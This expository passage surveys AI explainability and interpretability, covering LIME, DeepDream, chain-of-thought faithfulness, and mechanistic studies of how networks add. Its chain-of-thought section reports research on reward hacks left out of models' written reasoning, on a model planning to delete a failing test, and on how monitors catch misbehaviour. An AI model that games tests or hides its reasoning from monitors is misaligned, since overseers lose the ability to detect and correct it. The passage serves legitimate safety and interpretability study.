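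Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods help people in similar ways. A linear rule is simple enough to understand, and grey patches mark the parts of an image that made little difference. Ignoring large changes to the input also directs attention to the changes people might make. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would have reversed the decision, not how thousands of internal units responded. The European court that ruled on the Austrian phone contract suggested a similar kind of explanation.

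In the multiplication example, the linear rule omits *ab*, just as the ideal gas law omits the forces between molecules. Both omissions are harmless in some conditions and serious in others. But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, and they have more accurate equations to check it against. A person who has only the linear rule doesn't know how far from (2, 3) it is safe to use.

Whether an idealization is harmless also depends on what people use it for. Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that assumed, to save computing time, that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres. In the model, nitrogen from farms could travel much further, so the results overstated farms' share of the pollution. The shortcut might have been acceptable for estimating total pollution, but it was a bad way to work out who had caused it.

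Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that a false explanation can succeed as an idealization, but argues that LIME and SHAP often don't. One possible standard requires an explanation to give the same output as the model for every input. In tests that Sullivan cites, the best method approached 85% agreement with the model, and LIME often did worse. It seems unfair to judge LIME by that standard, because LIME is designed to match the model only near one input.

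A more suitable test is to remove every feature that the explanation marks as irrelevant and see whether the model's decision stays the same. For the wolf photograph, this would mean greying out everything except the snow. If the classifier still labelled the image "wolf", the explanation would pass the test for that photograph. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested these methods this way, but thought it was a bad sign that they are so easy to manipulate.

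Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often seem to give conflicting results about which features matter, and that successful uses may be rare at present. Fleisher disputes only the claim that such explanations can never work. Fleisher also addresses how anyone could know that a post-hoc explanation is true. Scientists face the same difficulty with bats and the climate, Fleisher argues, because they can understand them only through models, which they judge by their predictions and other virtues. The comparison is less apt for neural networks because engineers can read every weight, which gives them a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the explanation.

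Rudin and Fleisher are each partly right, because they are asking for different things. The applicant can use a rule that the bank's network never computes to understand why the bank refused the loan, at least well enough to know what would have changed the decision. But an applicant who concluded from this rule that the network adds up weighted features would be wrong about the algorithm.

### Dumbbells with arms

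Creel's other example begins with a label instead of a particular input. Google researchers used a visualisation tool called DeepDream to find out what an image-recognition network had learned to count as a dumbbell. As Creel describes it, they started from an image of random noise, made two random modifications, and used the network to determine which was closer to "dumbbell". They repeated this many times. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also the forearms and biceps of people lifting them.

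The researchers treated the arms as an artifact. They suggested that the network had failed to learn the essence of a dumbbell, perhaps because it had never been trained on a picture of one without an arm. Creel points out that this judgement relies on the researchers' own idea of a dumbbell. People make dumbbells to lift them, so someone could reasonably count a lifting arm as part of the concept. Whether the arms are an artifact depends partly on what people want the network for. It would still be unreliable for a shop that wanted to sort photographs of dumbbells on shelves.

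Creel classifies the discovery as run transparency because it revealed a feature of the training data that the researchers would probably not have found from the network's correct answers. This classification is doubtful because the pictures don't come from running the network on a user's photograph. They show what kind of input gets a high score for "dumbbell", which is again a fact about the input-output function.

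Creel's label is most defensible if the run in question is the training run, but the network's pictures are only indirect evidence about that run. The researchers wrote "maybe" when they suggested that the training photographs always included arms, and they could have checked by looking at the photographs. A network might still produce pictures with arms if a tenth of its training photographs showed dumbbells alone. Someone with only the pictures has a good hypothesis about the training run, but would have run transparency if they also had the photographs and the training log.

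To find out how much the arms matter, the researchers could also give the network photographs of a dumbbell alone, an arm alone, and the two together. If it recognised the dumbbell equally well with and without the arm, the arms in the pictures would be a harmless association. If it failed without the arm, they would have found a fault. According to Creel, researchers usually correct such a fault by retraining the network on better examples, because it is hard to tell which groups of neurons to change.

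### Written reasoning

Many large language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Given 47 × 86, a model might write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then give the total, 4,042. Anyone can check these lines, but they only resemble a trace of the model's steps, because a large model performs billions of calculations to produce each word and none of those appear in the text.

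The text can still be part of the process, because a language model calculates each new word from the words before it, including those it has just written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that models need to write down their reasoning for sufficiently hard tasks, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. Someone could test whether a model uses a line of its working by changing 282 to 292 and letting the model continue. If it answers 4,052, it has used the altered line. If it still answers 4,042, it may have corrected the mistake or obtained the answer without the line.

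A model can also use its written reasoning but leave out something else that affected the answer. Suppose it answers B to an exam question, but switches to C when somebody adds a note saying that a professor chose C. If the written reasoning argues for C from the facts of the subject and never mentions the professor, a reader will misunderstand why the model chose C.

Readable reasoning can leave out the most important fact about how a model got its result. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a Google safety document on reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. Under one kind of training, the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The experiment was small and didn't involve a model that Google released, so the percentages are weak evidence about models in general.

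Written reasoning can still be very useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that checking it can be far more effective than checking only a model's actions and outputs. Researchers usually have a second AI model do the checking. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that report, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly passes. A monitor that caught 80% of bad cases and passed 90% of harmless ones would score 0.72, and one that flagged every case would score 0.

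The text can get a high score without accurately recording the steps. If a model writes that it will delete a failing test, a monitor can catch the plan even if the text doesn't explain how the model arrived at it. People can use written reasoning, like a LIME explanation, to detect a problem without learning the algorithm.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two properties that bear on whether a model's written reasoning is part of how it reaches an answer. The first is how well the model solves problems without writing any reasoning. If it can find an answer that way, the written steps may be unnecessary, and a reader can't assume that they produced the answer. The second is how far the model can control what its reasoning contains. The more control it has, the less safely a reader can treat the text as a by-product of solving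 the problem. OpenAI rightly calls both properties imperfect proxies. A model that could do without written reasoning might still use it and describe its method accurately.

The first property is becoming more common. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence suggesting that models that are better at predicting text can also do more without writing out their reasoning. The argument that hard tasks require written steps therefore covers fewer tasks as models improve, though it may still hold for the hardest ones. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

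Developers may be able to counteract part of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by *mutual information*, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. For example, reasoning that leaves no doubt about which of two answers is coming, when both had seemed equally likely, supplies one bit of information. They tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

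These results are promising for monitoring, but text can help a reader predict a model's answer without explaining how the model found it. A model that wrote "the answer will be 4,042" before giving that answer would let the reader predict the output with certainty without showing how it multiplied. In the exam example, a long argument for C would make the answer just as predictable whether or not it mentioned the professor. A reader could discover the professor's influence by removing the note and running the model again, but would have to examine the network's weights and activity to learn how the note changed the answer.

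## Recovering the algorithm from a network's weights

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's learned algorithm from its weights and internal activity. They can record every number in a network, so they begin with process transparency and look for high-level rules that account for the numbers. They have come closest to success with a small network that does a kind of addition.

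### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised these pairs, and got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

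From the weights, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by turning around a circle. Suppose someone spaces the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, so that each has its own angle. Turning through the angle for 100 and then the angle for 50 leads to the point for 37, because one full turn uses up 113. The network stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle, and its middle layers combine them using a formula from school trigonometry:

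$$\cos(A + B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The last layer then compares the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer *c*.

The network does this on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next covers *k*/113 of a full turn. The total score for a candidate is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right).$$

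When *a* is 100 and *b* is 50, the candidate 37 makes *a* + *b* − *c* equal to 113. Every term is then the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that a single circle would be imprecise because near misses also score highly. With *k* = 1 alone, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

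Nobody programmed this algorithm, but it fits on one line, and people can use it to reason about the network. For instance, reversing the sign of the second number's sines should make the network subtract instead of add.

### Changing the network's insides

Many other procedures give the same right answers as the formula, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by intervening on the network. They had found simple trigonometric formulas, each using one frequency, that closely matched the activity of 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer. When they replaced that activity with the formulas' values, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by only 3%.

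They also removed frequencies from the final scores. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced an already tiny loss by 70%. When they deleted only the part of the middle layer's activity that the last layer turns into these frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

These experiments are much better evidence about the algorithm than LIME provides, because they changed the calculation itself, while LIME changes only a model's inputs. The account is still approximate. It explains about 95% of the variation in the final scores, and 79 units don't fit their formulas well. But the network improved when the researchers removed from the scores the part that the formula doesn't explain, so that part probably contributes little to the network's right answers.

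The algorithm also helped to explain why the network improved so suddenly. Nanda and colleagues took earlier versions of the network and kept only the five frequencies in their scores. These restricted versions began to improve between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the complete network was still failing on new pairs. The algorithm had been forming gradually, and the complete network's accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers. Stein and Raidl doubted that people could understand how a network's weights develop, but Nanda and colleagues partly did so by first working out what the finished weights do.

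### The Clock and the Pizza

Another network may do the same task in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 instead of 113. Some used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock, and others used one it calls the Pizza.

A clock face shows how the Pizza algorithm works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half of their sum, 4. The numbers 10 and 6 also add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

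This method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still a problem. The network reduces this problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

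The Pizza's score for a candidate on one circle is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a - b)}{59}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{59}\right).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite, so the score for the right answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, unlike in the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the algorithms apart. For one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a fair approximation and misidentified the algorithm.

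Small differences in design affected which algorithm a network learned. The Clock requires multiplication, which a network can do through *attention*, a mechanism that sets how much weight each part of the input gets. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. When the researchers held attention constant, the networks tended to learn the Pizza, which needs only absolute values. These are easy to build from ReLUs, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and a few didn't use circles at all.

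*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) seeks a single abstract algorithm behind these solutions, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how two-layer networks learn their frequencies from random starting weights. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on what people want to know, as it did with the two versions of Euclid's method. Someone predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to treat them as different, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

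### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers trained these small networks to do one thing, whereas a large language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and its billions of weights also support its other abilities. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company traced addition inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company described the model's activity in terms of *features*, such as "this number ends in 9", and mapped how they affect one another.

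The longer account on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for interpretability research, describes two parallel paths that the model uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other uses a memorised table of last digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

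The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The arithmetic is correct, but the mechanism the researchers had traced contains no carrying. According to Anthropic, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and learned to add through a separate process. The model gave its description after the answer, so this case doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable.

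The same last-digit feature turned up in texts that don't mention addition. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, where the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the account implies.

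Anthropic acknowledges that, even for short prompts, its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of the tools. A person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method therefore gives a partial account of how the model handles certain sums, which is far from functional transparency for the whole model.

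*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a different account of addition. It found that language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out like a spring, and that GPT-J adds by turning the helix as the Clock does. The two accounts may be similar, because a number's position around a circle with ten points gives its last digit, and its position along the helix gives its approximate size. But the researchers studied different models, which may add differently.

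### Six months after August

One of the most detailed results of 2026 concerns how language models answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent the months in a circle. Since small networks add by moving around circles, researchers could reasonably have expected a language model to answer by moving six steps around the circle from August.

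Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses ordinary addition to calculate with months. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same method for days of the week and hours of the day.

The main evidence comes from copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When the researchers copied it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Copying from questions whose answers are the same month could produce different numbers, such as 3 and 15 for March, which would be hard to explain if the model had already worked out the month. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February.

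Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's units. These units form groups that track the sum on circles with different numbers of points, including 2, 5 and 10. The copied state sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that questions about months don't require the model to represent hundreds. The circles they found in ordinary addition have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 points. All these numbers divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same place on every circle.

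Knowing the algorithm also helps locate mistakes. The model often gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October". The researchers took questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied its internal state from each one into an addition problem. This produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. An engineer who knew only that the answer was wrong might have tried to improve the addition.

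The account is incomplete. Copying from sums into questions about months, days and hours produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each, but often failed. To change the model's answers by adjusting the circles directly, the researchers had to make the adjustment ten times stronger than the model's normal activity, which they take as a sign that other parts of the model also matter. The model represents the months in a circle but doesn't use that circle for the addition, so it is risky to infer an algorithm from the way a network stores information.

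### When several algorithms fit

All these accounts would be less useful if a quite different algorithm fitted the same network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

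There is more than one way to compute XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers after everything else has been removed. They found 85, with an average of about 536 ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical operations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and copied activity between runs of the network to find places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

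Two people can interpret the same unit differently because they choose different thresholds. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. Someone who counts anything above 0.5 as "yes" will conclude that the unit checks whether at least one input is 1, while someone who uses a threshold of 1.5 will conclude that it checks whether both are. Describing the unit as adding its inputs would avoid choosing a threshold, so some of the disagreement comes from insisting on yes-or-no descriptions.

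Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm in different places. Both can be correct if the network runs the algorithm in both places, so the count may include explanations that don't conflict. Two different algorithms also passed the same test perfectly, which is a more serious problem for functional transparency.

XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from small amounts of noise), so a test can rule out few explanations. The researchers found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several tasks, at least for up to four tasks. But when they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They accept that large language models might not have the same problem, but argue that anyone who thinks they don't needs to show why.

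One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This reply works when the rival explanations agree about every case that people care about. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree without limit about new data. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices and found that the circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

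Another reply is to set stricter standards for explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation, so preferring the smallest circuit is not enough. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing it in several independent ways. Nanda and colleagues met much of this standard for the Clock account by examining the weights, the activity of individual units and the effects of removing what the formula omits.

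### When the translation does the work

To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers must specify which internal activity corresponds to which step. This correspondence is called an *alignment map*. The simplest maps assign each step to particular units. Linear maps allow a step to correspond to a weighted combination of units, as with the taxi network whose two units held the sum and the difference of kilometres and minutes. Non-linear maps can be much more complicated.

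Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that does the task, so the test is almost worthless without limits on the map. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, and that for any desired output, each layer has some pattern of activity that produces it.

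The taxi network shows the idea behind the proof. When its units hold 5 and 1, the ride must have been 3 kilometres with 2 minutes of waiting. A complicated enough map can therefore compute from the units that the number of kilometres is odd, although the network never uses that fact. If a researcher changes "odd" to "even", the map can also carry out the proposed algorithm itself and set the units to values that make the rest of the network give the output the algorithm predicts.

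Sutter and colleagues found that computers can learn such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched language models perfectly even when the models still had their random starting weights and couldn't do the task. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

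An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that linear maps reflect something the model really does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of an algorithm's variable in a pretrained large language model, though there are examples in smaller networks. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because some link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb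 was singular or plural.

A more promising response is to test the map on examples that differ from its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match no longer held. A map that captured a real step in the model's calculation should have worked for the new names too.

The account of Llama's addition does well by this standard. Feucht and colleagues used linear maps to find the relevant activity, so parasitic features were a risk. But they fitted their description of the circles on ordinary sums alone, then used it to change the model's answers about months, days and hours. A map that had memorised its training examples would be unlikely to transfer like this. The Clock account is safer still, because it relies on only a few sines and cosines, so the translation could do little of the addition itself.

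### A network with 432 weights

The tests that rule out bad explanations don't show when an explanation is complete. Accuracy is not enough, since a copy of the whole network would be perfectly accurate. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that under its definition any circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful."

*AlgZoo* (Alignment Research Center, January 2026) proposes a stricter standard and a collection of tiny networks to try it on. Under this standard, an explanation of a network should let people estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as good as one made by testing the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

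ARC's simplest example has ten weights. It receives two numbers and has to point to the smaller one. ARC worked out that the network in effect multiplies each number by a constant and compares the results. When the two numbers are close, the constants agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only if the numbers are almost equal. From this ARC calculated an error rate of about

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

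which is very close to the measured rate. Getting an equally good estimate by testing would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

The next network has 32 weights and finds the second largest of three numbers. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, and used what it had learned to build a better version by hand, raising the accuracy from 98.5% to 99.99%. ARC also studied a network with 432 weights that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It built a larger network by hand that reaches 99% on this task. But ARC doesn't fully understand the trained network, and can't yet estimate that network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by random testing.

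Parts of that network are clear. One unit tracks the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another records how far the latest number exceeds it. They use the same trick as the one-line ReLU network that returns the larger of two numbers. Other units hold the largest number outside one particular position, which is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the new maximum. But ARC could explain only five of the 16 units this way. Most of the others have many strong connections, and the small errors in each approximate description add up.

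This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes for complete functional transparency in language models, which can easily do the same task and have billions of weights. It doesn't show that partial explanations are useless. ARC's standard also differs from Creel's, because someone could know the high-level rules without being able to calculate how often the network departs from them. Conversely, a computer might produce an excellent estimate by reasoning that no person could follow. ARC acknowledges this by calling its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

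### Shorter proofs

Knowing an algorithm can sometimes make verification require much less work. A computer could verify the one-line ReLU network for all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by running it a million times. Someone who understands the algorithm needs to consider only two cases, depending on which number is larger.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, turned this idea into a way to measure understanding. They studied small transformers that return the largest of several numbers. The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. For four numbers between 0 and 63, that means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. A researcher who knows how the network finds the maximum can try to write a shorter proof that covers many inputs at once.

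*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program called a verifier, *V*, receives the network's weights, θ, and an explanation, *E*, and calculates a figure that the network's accuracy can't fall below:

$$V(\theta, E) \leq \text{accuracy}$$

A good explanation should give a high guaranteed accuracy with little computation. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the verifier has to allow for more possible errors, so the guaranteed accuracy falls or the proof gets longer. The verifier therefore doesn't have to assume the explanation is correct. The method can grade explanations however researchers found them. *Evaluating Explanations* lists later work on it by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

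Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and that the guaranteed accuracy was a useful measure of how faithful an explanation was. This is direct evidence that functional transparency can help with verification. But they call the evidence preliminary, and it comes from very simple networks. They also could not shorten one part of the proof much, and writing the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the networks.

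The biggest obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call *structureless errors*, the small differences between a network's weights and the tidy algorithm that people attribute to it. Suppose 100 such errors each change the score of the right answer by 0.01, up or down. If their directions are random, they will mostly cancel out, leaving a typical total of about 0.1. But without information about their directions, a proof must allow for a total of 1. If the right answer is normally ahead by 0.5, the network will almost always be correct, yet the proof can't guarantee it. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behavior instead of worst-case guarantees. ARC's estimates are of this kind, but approximation errors were also one reason its attempt on the network with 432 weights failed.

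Understanding a network's algorithm doesn't always make its answers easier to verify. A computer can quickly run the network that adds modulo 113 on all 12,769 pairs, so its answers can be checked without knowing about the circles. A proof also needs a precise statement of what the right answer is, which is easy to give for the largest of several numbers, but the hospital has no formula for which images show cancer. It could prove how accurate its network is on a fixed collection of images with known diagnoses, but running the network on each image would do that just as well. Understanding the learned algorithm would be more useful for checking whether the network relies on a mark in the corner, which tests on those images might not reveal.
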